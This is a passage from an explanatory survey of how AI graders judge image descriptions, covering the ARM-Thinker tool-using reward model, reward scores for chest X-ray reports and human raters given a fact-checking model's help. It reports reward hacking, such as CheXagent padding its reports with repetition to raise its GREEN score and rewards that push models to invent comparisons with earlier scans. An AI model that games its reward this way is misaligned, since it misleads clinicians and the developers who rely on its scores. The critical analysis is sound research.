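| Crop and zoom | An image and the corners of a box | The region inside the box, enlarged if it is very small |
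| Page search | A document and a query | Up to five pages, side by side in one image |
| Page lookup | A document and a page number | That page |
| 19 instruction checks | An answer and a rule, such as "between 120 and 150 words" | True or false |

Only the instruction checks return a verdict. The other tools return images, which ARM-Thinker has to read itself. If it mistakes a 6 for an 8 on an enlarged sign, it has no separate text-recognition tool to catch the error. The page tools also shrink each page to at most 1,120 pixels on its longer side. For a letter-size page, that is about 100 pixels per inch, so a digit in ten-point type is roughly ten pixels tall.

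*VR-Thinker* (2025) uses a similar loop to compare generated videos. Reward models for video usually receive a limited number of frames at the start and can miss what happens between them. VR-Thinker can fetch more frames as it reasons. Its 7B version reached 75.6% to 82.3% accuracy on three video preference tests, the best among open models. The models compared also differ in their training, so the scores don't show how much the extra frames helped.

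### Flawed answers made to order

A grader learns by comparing answers, but most of the datasets that suited ARM-Thinker's tools gave only the correct answer to each question. Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write a related but flawed answer to pair with each correct one, then removed pairs whose answers were too similar. They also used about 40,000 examples from LLaVA-Critic, an existing preference dataset that involves no tool calls.

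Ding and colleagues dropped questions that the base model got right in all five attempts. Stronger models then graded the remaining pairs in the tool loop, and the researchers kept the transcripts with the right format, the right verdict and working tool calls. This left about 6,000 tool examples, covering image zooming, documents and instructions. They used these and the LLaVA-Critic examples for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They later write that ARM-Thinker learned to call tools "without explicit tool-use supervision", which is hard to reconcile with this fine-tuning.

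The labels on these pairs are reliable because the developers know which answer has the planted error. However, planted errors may differ from the ones that vision-language models make on their own. In the tool data, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the wrong answers and the right ones came from the datasets, so a grader could learn to recognize GPT-4o-mini's style instead of checking the image. Testing the trained grader on such pairs without the images would show how much it relies on style, but the paper reports no such test.

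Ding and colleagues were more careful about this in ARMBench-VL, their benchmark for graders that use tools. A single large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote both the right and the wrong answers to the questions about images and documents. They instructed it to keep the style and length similar and to use a confident tone in both.

### Two stages of reward

Reinforcement learning with GRPO came next, on about 20,000 zooming questions and 4,000 document questions. The first stage rewards the model for using tools at all:

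$$R_{\text{tool}} = R_f + R_{\text{try}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{calls} > 0]$$

$R_f$ is a reward for the correct format and $R_{\text{try}}$ a bonus for making at least one call. Whether the verdict is right makes no difference at this stage. The second stage brings in the verdict:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} R_f + R_{\text{try}} & \text{wrong verdict, at least one call} \\ R_f + R_a & \text{right verdict, no successful call} \\ R_f + R_a + R_{\text{succ}} & \text{right verdict, at least one successful call} \end{cases}$$

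Here $R_a$ is the reward for a right verdict and $R_{\text{succ}}$ is a bonus for a successful call. The formula has no case for a wrong verdict without a call, which presumably earns only $R_f$. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the rewards. If they were, for example, 0.5 for the format, 0.2 for trying a call, 1 for a right verdict and 0.5 for a successful call, a wrong verdict after a call would earn 0.7, a right verdict without a call 1.5, and a right verdict with a successful call 2.0.

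Ding and colleagues say that the last bonus rewards tool use that "directly contributes to a correct prediction", but the formula doesn't measure that contribution. If ARM-Thinker had guessed 89706 and then retrieved a blank page, it would have received the same 2.0 as it did for finding the address on page 5.

Making the bonus smaller wouldn't necessarily help, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose four attempts at a question all reach the right verdict, two with a successful tool call and two without. Their rewards are 2.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 1.5, so the attempts with a call get a weight of +1 and the others −1. With a bonus of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the weights would be the same. Training would therefore encourage a call even on questions the model can answer reliably without one. Removing the easiest questions makes such groups less common but doesn't eliminate them, especially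 as the model improves.

Ding and colleagues compared their reward with two simpler ones. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the model made about 0.7 tool calls per case and reached 77.5% accuracy. With a fixed bonus for any call, it made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5%. Their own reward gave the highest accuracy, with about 1.12 calls. They take the steady number of calls as a sign that the model had learned to call tools when they are useful. But the average would be much the same if the model made one call on nearly every case, whether or not it needed to.

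### Did the call cause the verdict?

One way to find out is to change what the tool returns. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* with models that answer questions about images. Whenever a model tried to zoom in, they gave it a crop of the same shape from a random part of the image.

On V*, a test of small details in large photographs, the model DeepEyes scored 83.3% with real crops, 83.8% with random ones and 83.3% with no tool. Another model, Mini-o3, fell from 87.8% to 23.6% with random crops. Part of the drop occurred because Mini-o3 detected that the crops were wrong and requested more until it ran out of calls, but its behavior clearly depended on what the crops showed.

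Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of single calls. Let $g$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct option minus the probability it gives to the strongest wrong one. Their measure, Visual Evidence Gain, is

$$\mathrm{VEG} = (g_{\text{real}} - g_{\text{before}}) - (g_{\text{random}} - g_{\text{before}})$$

A real crop raised DeepEyes's $g$ by 0.41 on average, and a random crop raised it by 0.36, so most of the increase came from making a call, whatever it returned. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't distinguish useful calls from calls whose output made no difference, and a bonus for successful calls would reward both.

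ARM-Thinker may be more like Mini-o3 than DeepEyes. One could test this by replacing page 5 with another page of the same document and checking whether ARM-Thinker still prefers 89706. Ding and colleagues don't report such a test.

*FaithEyes* (2026) points out the same weakness in methods that give a bonus whenever a correct answer comes with a tool call. It cites a finding that only about half of correct answers involved a call that captured the object in question. *CodeV* (2025) checks directly whether the crop contains the object. A similar check for ARM-Thinker would be easy on documents, because ARMBench-VL records which page holds the evidence.

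### The same model with tools on and off

The paper's headline gain of 16.2 points on reward-model tests is an average over three benchmarks, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B before training as the baseline:

| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 50.1 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| RewardBench-2 (text only) | 47.1 | 59.6 | 65.5 |
| ARMBench-VL | 46.1 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Average | 47.8 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

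ARM-Thinker's average is 0.9 points lower than GPT-4o's, although the paper says that ARM-Thinker surpasses it. RewardBench-2 contains no images, so the 12.5-point gain on that benchmark can't come from looking at images more closely.

On the four tool-use tests, ARM-Thinker averages 76.5, up 9.6 points from 66.9 for the same baseline. These tests have it answer questions about detailed photographs instead of grading answers, so they show that it learned to zoom in usefully but don't directly measure how well it grades.

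Ding and colleagues also tested both models with the tools switched on and off:

| Test | Base model, tools off | Base model, tools on | ARM-Thinker, tools off | ARM-Thinker, tools on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMBench-VL (grading) | 46.1 | 44.3 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| V* | 75.4 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 86.4 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 69.1 | 60.1 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 64.6 | 51.8 | 70.5 | 73.7 |

ARM-Thinker gained 18.5 points on ARMBench-VL and keeps 13.1 of them with the tools off. The tools account for the other 5.4 points, or about 29% of the gain, and for between 32% and 38% of the gain on the three answering tests. The paper calls ARM-Thinker without tools "comparable" to the base model, although it scores 13 points higher at grading. The untrained model did worse with tools on every test, so the tools helped only after the model had been trained to use them.

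Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, found a similar split in two models that learned to answer questions with a cropping tool. By their measure, changes in the tool's effect made up 30% of the total change during training for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ARM-Thinker's base model, and 22% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They also trained both models without the tool. When tested without it, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.4% if it had been trained without the tool and 63.6% if it had been trained with it. Running the same control on ARM-Thinker would show whether it needed any training with tools to gain its 13 points.

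Ma and colleagues also examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got wrong after calling the tool. In 52 cases the crop was wrong. In 37, the crop contained the evidence but the model still answered wrongly.

### Near chance on long documents

ARMBench-VL has 1,499 cases in three parts, and ARM-Thinker's results vary a lot between them:

| Part | Cases | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
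|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small details in images | 550 | 51.8 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Following instructions | 489 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Long documents | 460 | 41.1 | 52.4 | 58.7 |

Most cases offer two choices and some offer four, so random guessing would score about 46% on small details and 50% on the other two parts. The base model's overall score was therefore close to chance. ARM-Thinker scored barely above chance on long documents, the kind of task in the zip-code example. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the page search found the right page, so the low score could come from the search or from how the model read the pages.

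In the paper's results, ARM-Thinker's largest gain is 28.4 points on following instructions, compared with 15.8 on fine details and 11.3 on long documents. The paper says, however, that the largest gains were on long documents and fine details. Many of the instruction tools count words or sentences, or look for keywords, so they don't check anything about an image.

This also makes the comparison with and without tools harder to interpret, because Ding and colleagues report only the average over the three parts. If the tools had helped only with instructions, raising that score by about 16 points, the average would still have risen by 5.4. Separate results for each part would show how much the tools help ARM-Thinker verify what is in an image.

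### Looking in order, without tools

Since ARM-Thinker kept most of its gain with the tools off, better habits of checking might explain much of it. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, tested this idea with a prompt that makes a judge work in a fixed order:

1. Describe the images.
2. List the claims in each answer.
3. Check each claim against the descriptions.
4. Compare the answers on a set of criteria.
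5. Give each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

The descriptions come first because models tend to attend less to an image as they write more text. The judge already has both answers when it writes the descriptions. Unlike the captions in Zou and colleagues' test, the descriptions can therefore include details that the answers mention.

Kumar and colleagues compared this prompt with an open-ended one on an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They used 500 samples from each of two parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences:

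| Prompt | Image editing | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 62.4% | 53.4% |
| Fixed order | 66.2% | 55.1% |

The gains of 3.8 and 1.7 points correspond to 19 and eight or nine samples, respectively. Elsewhere in the paper, the same untrained model scores 59.5% and 57.3% on the full sets of 1,000, so its baseline varied by three or four points between measurements. The second gain could easily be chance, and it is the more relevant one here because the answers in image editing are pictures. The new prompt also includes detailed criteria for each task, which may have helped if the open-ended prompt lacked them. Zou and colleagues' BIRCH, which improved all eight judges they tried, is better evidence that a procedure can help without tools.

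MJ1 improved much more after training. Its average across the benchmark's four parts rose from 58.5% to 77.0%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. Kumar and colleagues rewarded the judge for correct verdicts and for switching its preference when they swapped the two answers along with its notes on them. Before they added the reward for switching, the judge picked the first answer about twice as often as the second during training.

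MJ1's 18.5-point gain equals ARM-Thinker's on ARMBench-VL. The match means little because the tests and base models differ, but MJ1's result shows that a judge can improve this much through training without calling tools. Kumar and colleagues didn't train a version without the five steps, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the fixed order.

### When the user can't check the answer

In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested tools and order separately. Their benchmark covers assistants that describe surroundings to blind or low-vision people. If an assistant wrongly says a path is clear, a user who can't see it may walk into something, so users depend on grading during development to catch such errors.

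Each test case has a video clip, a question and an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 planted one of twelve kinds of failure in the answer, such as a safety violation or an important omission. The judge can name up to two kinds of failure and succeeds if one of them is right, so guessing would score about 17%. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the seven judges, at 52.6%. It was weak at noticing missing evidence, internal contradictions, and failures to ask the user for clarification.

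Zhao and colleagues then built an aid called VIA-Judge-Agent, which requires no training. It works in four stages:

1. The judge checks the wording of the answer without the video.
2. Tools find objects in the video, estimate their distance and position, and follow them over time.
3. The judge uses this evidence to check what the answer claims to see, then its reasoning, then its advice.
4. The aid returns the two failures about which the judge is most confident.

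They removed the tools and the staged workflow in turn, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. Adding the judge's score with no aid, from a larger sample of the same benchmark, gives all four combinations:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without the workflow | 24.8% | 21.1% |
| With the workflow | 25.9% | 29.8% |

The workflow alone added about one point, which could be due to the different samples. The tools alone made the judge worse. Together, the workflow and tools added about five points, so the benefit seems to come from combining them. This fits the finding that tools made ARM-Thinker's untrained base model worse. This is probably because a list of boxes and distances is of little use until the judge knows which claim to compare it with.

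GPT-5.4's average also rose with the full aid, from 52.5% to 56.4%, so better evidence and a better procedure can help even a much stronger judge. Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the breakdown with GPT-5.4, which might already work methodically enough to benefit from the tools alone.

Two blind or low-vision volunteers compared 40 pairs of answers over voice calls. In each pair, one answer had been rewritten using the aided judge's feedback and the other using the unaided judge's. The volunteers preferred the aided version 27 times and the unaided version seven times, with six ties. They assessed how clear, helpful, actionable and safe the answers seemed but couldn't check them against the video, so a clear answer with an invented detail could have won.

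Two researchers on the project compared the rewritten answers with the originals. Relative to feedback from the unaided judge, the aided feedback raised the share of wins by 27 points for indoor scenes, 15 for handling objects, and only 3 for outdoor walking, where a wrong answer is perhaps most dangerous.

### The cost of a judgment

The ARM-Thinker paper doesn't report how long a judgment takes or what it costs. The model makes about 1.1 tool calls per case, so it usually has to write at least twice and process an additional image or tool result, while an ordinary judge writes once. Zhao and colleagues report that a judgment on their videos took about 13.5 seconds without the aid and 64 to 124 seconds with it, mainly because of the visual tools.

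In reinforcement learning, grading eight answers to each of 10,000 questions takes 80,000 judgments. At 13.5 seconds each, that is about 12 days of computing on one machine, and at 64 to 124 seconds it is 59 to 115 days. Many machines can share the work, but the total computing time stays the same. Ding and colleagues didn't use ARM-Thinker's grades to train another model, so it isn't yet known whether doing so would reduce hallucinations enough to justify the computing time.

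A grader could save much of this time by calling tools only when it is unsure, but ARM-Thinker's bonus for successful calls works against that.

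## Expert reports as the check on chest X-ray descriptions

ARM-Thinker can enlarge part of an image, but a grader still has to recognize what that part shows. On a chest X-ray, a pale patch at the bottom of a lung may be fluid, infection or partly collapsed tissue, and most people can't tell which, however long they look. Radiologists can, but they rarely have time to grade thousands of answers. Hospitals do keep the reports radiologists have already written. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, contains about 228,000 chest X-ray examinations with the radiologist's report on each. A program can compare a model's report with the radiologist's without using the X-ray.

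### From two reports to one number

Suppose a radiologist reports a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and an enlarged heart. The model reports the effusion, misses the enlarged heart and invents a nodule. One of the model's two findings is right, so its precision $P$ is 1/2. It found one of the radiologist's two findings, so its recall $R$ is also 1/2. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{1}{2}$$

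Extracting the findings from free text is the hard part. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020, *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*) used software that picks out the disease and anatomy words in the model's report and the radiologist's, and rewards the overlap. In one of their examples, the model writes that a left pleural effusion has grown, while the radiologist writes that there is no left pleural effusion. The model still earns credit for contradicting the radiologist, because the words "pleural" and "effusion" appear in both reports.

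To stop this reward from encouraging too many diagnoses, they added a second model that compares each sentence with the most similar one in the other report and cancels the match if the two conflict. This model classified 77.8% of test pairs of radiology sentences correctly, so it also introduces errors.

Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, turned each report into a graph using RadGraph, a model trained on 500 reports in which radiologists had marked the findings and how they relate. A report might describe an opacity (a pale area) in the right lower lobe that suggests infection, and no pneumothorax (air outside the lung). Its graph would mark the opacity as present and the pneumothorax as absent, and link the opacity to the lobe and to the infection. Because absence is part of the label, "no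 pneumothorax" doesn't match "pneumothorax".

Delbrouck and colleagues tried three versions of the reward, each combined with a general measure of text similarity. They tested the trained models with CheXbert, a program that reads a report and labels which diseases it mentions:

| What has to match | F1 on five common findings |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 44.8 |
| Each word and its label | 59.4 |
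| Each word, its label and whether it has any link | 62.2 |
| Each word, its label and its exact links | 51.4 |

The strictest version did worst of the three. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that it was too strict to learn from, since only 20.4% of the links in the trained model's reports were correct. But the best version doesn't check what a link connects to. If the radiologist describes an opacity in the right lung and an effusion on the left, a report that swaps the two sides would still get full marks.

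Used alone, a reward for matching words also encourages strings such as "left lower right base uper opacities pleural" instead of sentences, so Delbrouck and colleagues combined it with other terms. Two radiologists then compared up to 100 pairs of reports from the resulting model and the one by Miura's group. On average, both preferred the newer model.

### Counting errors with GREEN

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, gave the comparison to a language model. It reads both reports, counts the findings on which they agree, and sorts the errors into six types: invented findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, and two kinds of error about comparisons with earlier scans. It also judges whether each error could affect the patient's care. Only those that could, called significant errors, count towards the score:

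$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

The report with one correct, one missed and one invented finding scores 1/3 if both errors are significant. If every error is a significant missed or invented finding, GREEN equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so the two scores always rank reports on the same X-ray in the same order. GREEN's advantage is in how it identifies findings and errors, including errors of side and severity that word matching can overlook.

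GPT-4 annotated 100,000 pairs of reports to train the scoring model, GREEN, and six radiologists had counted errors in another 200 pairs. On average, two radiologists differed by 0.83 significant errors per pair of reports, and GREEN differed from a radiologist by 1.02. GREEN therefore agrees with the radiologists almost as well as they agree with each other, though their own agreement isn't close.

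Preferences between reports were harder to predict. Two other radiologists each chose the better of two reports for 100 X-rays, and Ostmeier and colleagues kept the cases on which they agreed. GREEN picked the same report 62% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 75%, so it may have done no better than chance. The interval's width suggests that only about 50 of the 100 cases remained. If so, the two radiologists agreed about as often as they would have by chance, perhaps because both reports were often poor.

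### The best and worst of four reports

In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) used these scores to build preference pairs. A model called CheXagent wrote four reports for each of 80,000 MIMIC-CXR examinations. A scorer compared each one with the radiologist's report, and the highest- and lowest-scoring reports formed a pair for DPO or a similar method. Hein and colleagues tried two scorers, GREEN and BERTScore, which is a general measure of text similarity. They repeated the process with CheXagent-2, a stronger model, on 148,000 examinations.

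With GREEN as the scorer, the DPO version of CheXagent that scored highest on GREEN wrote 140 words per report, up from 56. Most of the extra text was repetition. If the scoring model counts a repeated finding as a second match, repeating the one correct finding in the earlier example would raise its score from 1/3 to 1/2. The preferred and rejected reports used for training differed in average length by only 6.9%, so training greatly amplified the difference.

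Hein and colleagues responded by dividing a report's GREEN score by the ratio of its length to the radiologist's whenever it was longer. They used this corrected score to choose among training settings, and the chosen DPO version's reports averaged 69 words. They didn't relabel the training pairs, so the original bias remained in the data. The correction would also penalize a report that is longer because it includes true details the radiologist left out.

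These are the results on the MIMIC-CXR test set. The last column averages four F1 scores based on CheXbert's labels:

| Model | Scorer for the pairs | GREEN | CheXbert average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent | None | 0.249 | 47.9 |
| CheXagent with DPO | GREEN | 0.325 | 51.4 |
| CheXagent with DPO | BERTScore | 0.285 | 53.7 |
| CheXagent-2 | None | 0.326 | 55.1 |
| CheXagent-2 with DPO | GREEN | 0.387 | 56.4 |
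| CheXagent-2 with DPO | BERTScore | 0.352 | 55.0 |

When GREEN chose the pairs, CheXagent-2's GREEN score rose by 19% but its CheXbert average rose by only 2%. A large gain on the measure used as the reward is therefore weak evidence that the reports improved as much. The older model had a better CheXbert average when the general text measure chose the pairs than when GREEN did, although GREEN tracks radiologists' error counts more closely. Hein and colleagues suggest that the models exploited GREEN more. CheXbert isn't fully independent evidence, because it takes the correct labels from the same radiologist's report.

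One radiologist marked the correct and incorrect statements in reports on three X-rays. For one X-ray, CheXagent-2 had wrongly described most of the lungs as clear and missed small effusions on both sides. After training, it described both findings correctly. Three chosen cases can't show how often such corrections happen, and Hein and colleagues say that a larger study with radiologists is still needed.

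The choice of score can also make reports shorter. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training on RadGraph's F1 alone produced very short reports and improved only that score. Three other rewards, including BERTScore, improved every measure in the comparison.

### A thousand X-rays and fourteen labels

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OraPO*, reduced the radiologist's report to a checklist. A program labels each of 14 categories, mostly diseases, as present or absent according to the report. GPT-4.1 then splits the model's report into single facts, and a language model decides which labels those facts support. The reward is

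$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight than precision. The paper doesn't state the value it used, but $\beta = 2$ shows the effect. Suppose a patient has two of the listed conditions. A report that names both, plus four the patient doesn't have, scores 0.71, while a report that names only one of the two and nothing else scores 0.56. Ordinary F1 would reverse the ranking, giving the first report 0.50 and the second 0.67.

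Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small general model, on only 1,000 examinations. The model had so little radiology knowledge that all eight sampled reports scored zero in about 30% of the early groups, and such groups give GRPO no training signal. OraPO therefore adds a DPO term that trains the model to favor the radiologist's report over its own, and gives this term more weight when many reports score zero. The radiologist's report thus serves as both a training example and a source of grades. In *EditGRPO*, Zhang, Malon and colleagues similarly insert sentence-level corrections into the model's sampled reports.

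In an ablation on CheXpert Plus, another public collection, most of the gain came from the fact-based reward. Average F1 was 0.089 when GRPO used a simple accuracy reward, 0.291 with the fact-based reward, and 0.341 with the DPO term as well. The best earlier system, MambaXray-L, reached 0.335 after training on 1.27 million examples.

OraPO misses fewer findings than MambaXray-L but raises more false alarms. Its recall was 0.832 and its precision 0.237, compared with 0.319 and 0.377 for MambaXray-L. On average across the labels, about three in four of OraPO's positive findings were therefore not in the radiologist's report. Chen and colleagues argue that missing a disease is worse than a false alarm, since a radiologist will review the draft. This trade-off may suit a tool meant to flag possible problems, but a doctor would still have to dismiss many false findings.

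A system can also get high recall by reporting a condition too often, whatever the X-ray shows. If 20% of patients have a condition, a system that reports it for every patient has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. Chen and colleagues don't compare OraPO with a system that reports every condition for every patient. That comparison would show how much of OraPO's score depends on the image.

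One test of OraPO doesn't rely on an old report. Three radiologists had independently labelled the X-rays of 200 patients, and the majority vote settled each label. On this set, OraPO's F1 was 0.288, slightly above MambaXray-L's 0.280 and slightly below the 0.301 of GPT-5 Thinking, a general model from 2025. This test is better evidence of clinical accuracy than the larger ones, but it still checks only the 14 labels.

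A sample report shows errors that the labels don't capture. The radiologist described an opacity in the lower left lung that "could represent pneumonia", a possible small effusion, and no change on a second X-ray four hours later. OraPO placed the opacity near the centre of the lung and stated that an effusion was present and had grown. The checker accepted the false claim of growth as support for the effusion label, so the claim helped earn the reward. Chen and colleagues plan to add location, side, severity and change over time to the check.

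### Missing scans and missing doubts

A radiologist often compares an X-ray with an earlier one and writes that the heart is "unchanged". A model that receives only the current image has no basis for this comparison, but GREEN can still count leaving it out as an error. Suppose the model gets three findings right and makes no other error. It scores 3/4 if GREEN treats the missing comparison as a significant error. If it writes "unchanged" and happens to be right, it scores 1. The reward can therefore encourage the model to make up comparisons with X-rays it hasn't received.

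GREEN also penalizes comparisons that the radiologist didn't make, but training still rewards guessing them if the guesses are usually right. In Hein and colleagues' example, CheXagent-2 described the outline of the heart as "stable" before training and the heart as "enlarged but stable" after. The radiologist's report contains no comparison. Developers could remove comparisons from the radiologists' reports before scoring, or give the model the earlier scan.

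These rewards also handle uncertainty badly. In the OraPO example, the possible pneumonia and the possible effusion both became positive labels, so the model earned full credit for stating the effusion as a fact. Delbrouck and colleagues found that their trained model almost never expressed uncertainty. About 30% of the words that the radiologists' reports marked as uncertain appeared in the model's reports as definitely present or definitely absent.

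Radiologists, like captioners, leave things out, especially normal findings and old, harmless ones. Their reports are still better references than captions in one way, because radiologists often state that a serious condition is absent. A grader that reads "No pneumothorax" can reject an invented pneumothorax with some confidence. But if the radiologist didn't think a healed rib fracture was worth mentioning, a yes-or-no checklist will record it as absent, and the model will lose reward for reporting it.

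The amount of detail in a report also limits what a model can learn from it. *Astra* (2026) applied GRPO to reports on CT scans and found that the training improved clinical scores on several datasets. The paper suggests that one collection of reports may have given too few useful rewards, and that the method works best with detailed, high-quality reports.

### X-rays that no radiologist has read

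GREEN, RadGraph and OraPO's fact checker all compare a generated description with a radiologist's report, without using the image. They let a developer reuse experts' existing judgments at very low cost, but they can't score a description of a new X-ray that has no report.

The trained model can still write reports on new X-rays, and the 200-patient test shows that some of what it learned carries over. But when it describes an effusion in a new patient, the grader used in training can't be used to check whether the effusion is there. A hospital would need a radiologist, or a grader that can read X-rays, to check the report.

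CheXalign's pairs could in principle train such a grader, as a reward model that is given the X-ray and the two reports but not the radiologist's report. DPO also produces a score of this kind, which RLAIF-V used to choose among new answers. A developer could test either one by having it rank pairs of reports on X-rays outside the training set and comparing its rankings with those of several radiologists looking at the images. Hein and colleagues evaluate the reports their models write but don't test the models as graders.

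## Human raters given search results or a machine's verdict

Few human raters are radiologists, and the crowdworkers who compared answers for LLaVA-RLHF didn't get the captions. An aid on the screen could help these raters catch more hallucinations, or it could lead them to copy its mistakes. The most detailed test of this used text instead of images. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in a chatbot's answers with different kinds of help from a fact-checking model.

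### Checking a chatbot's sentences

The test set had 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority label served as the answer key. The raters being tested came from Prolific, a site that recruits people for online studies, and needed no fact-checking experience. They could search the web themselves, whether or not they were given an aid.

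The model was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

The model's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters without help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' votes for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure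 accuracy.

### Nine kinds of help

Jain and colleagues then divided raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help and each of the others received a different selection of the model's output. These are some of the results on the 280 low-confidence sentences, in per cent:

| What the raters received | Accuracy | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
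|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
| Two full outputs, arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9 | – | – |
| The model's verdict, without a rater | 60.5 | 100 | 0 |

The 45% does not appear in the paper's text, but it follows from the other figures in that row and the model's accuracy. One chart shows 69.3% for the unaided group instead of 67.3%, but only 67.3% is consistent with the split between right and wrong verdicts.

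Only quotes without a verdict raised accuracy significantly, by 6 points (p = 0.023). This is fairly weak evidence, because the researchers compared nine aids with the same unaided group. If none of the aids had any effect and the nine comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result this strong.

### Following the machine when it is wrong

Raters over-rely on an aid when they trust it more than it deserves. Jain and colleagues measured this by comparing the accuracy of raters with and without an aid on sentences where the model's verdict was wrong. If the aided raters do worse, the aid has led some of them to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided. Raters under-rely on the aid when they give a wrong answer even though the model's verdict was right.

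In the table, raters who received the model's reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided raters when the model was right, but fell from 61.5% to about 45% when it was wrong. These gains and losses almost cancelled out, so the aid changed the average little. The evidence for over-reliance is much stronger than the evidence that quotes help (p < 0.001). A verdict shown with a confidence score had a similar but smaller effect, while a verdict by itself did no significant harm.

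The raters over-relied on the model despite several warnings that it could be wrong. In a separate experiment, an accuracy bonus worth an hour's pay didn't reduce over-reliance either.

Quotes from web pages may be safer because the rater still has to draw the conclusion. However, a verdict can be wrong even when the quotes behind it are accurate, because the model may have found the right page and misunderstood it. A rater who reads that page can do better. The results therefore don't show how raters respond to misleading quotes.

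Practice also changed the results. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the low-confidence sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotes no longer helped significantly. Showing raters the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

This weakens the study's main result. Combining the model's ratings with those of people who had quotes scored 91.3% on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the people were unaided. The unaided ratings came from the first round, while many people in the aided group could have taken part before. In the later round, where both groups had practice, the two combinations scored 90.5% and 90.3%.

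### Stronger models, fewer corrections

Two follow-up studies tested other kinds of help on a wider range of text tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), raters received GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from raters adopting correct suggestions. On questions the model got wrong, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

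Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was being deceptive. They combined three people's answers to each question by vote. One form of help gave raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The other used Gemini to split the question into smaller ones and answer most of them.

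| Help | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy where the model was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the models' errors. Offering raters alternatives didn't solve the problem. On one deception dataset, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change.

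Showing people a trustworthy source may not be enough to keep them from being misled by a machine's explanation. *Beyond Detection* (2025) showed people explanations from a fact-checking system alongside explanations from Snopes, a fact-checking website. The combination worked best when the two agreed, but when the system was wrong, a persuasive explanation from it could undermine the one from Snopes.

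Giving human raters an aid can make their grades less independent. If the aid misreads a sign and raters approve the same misreading as a result, the preference pairs will contain the same mistake as pairs graded by the aid alone, despite the added cost of human raters.

### Critiques and opposing arguments

A critique points out faults in an answer and leaves the rater to decide how serious they are. In 2024, OpenAI tested a model called CriticGPT that writes critiques of code. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Finding more faults also meant inventing more. With images, an invented fault, such as a mug reported missing from a desk when it is there, could lead a rater to reject a correct description.

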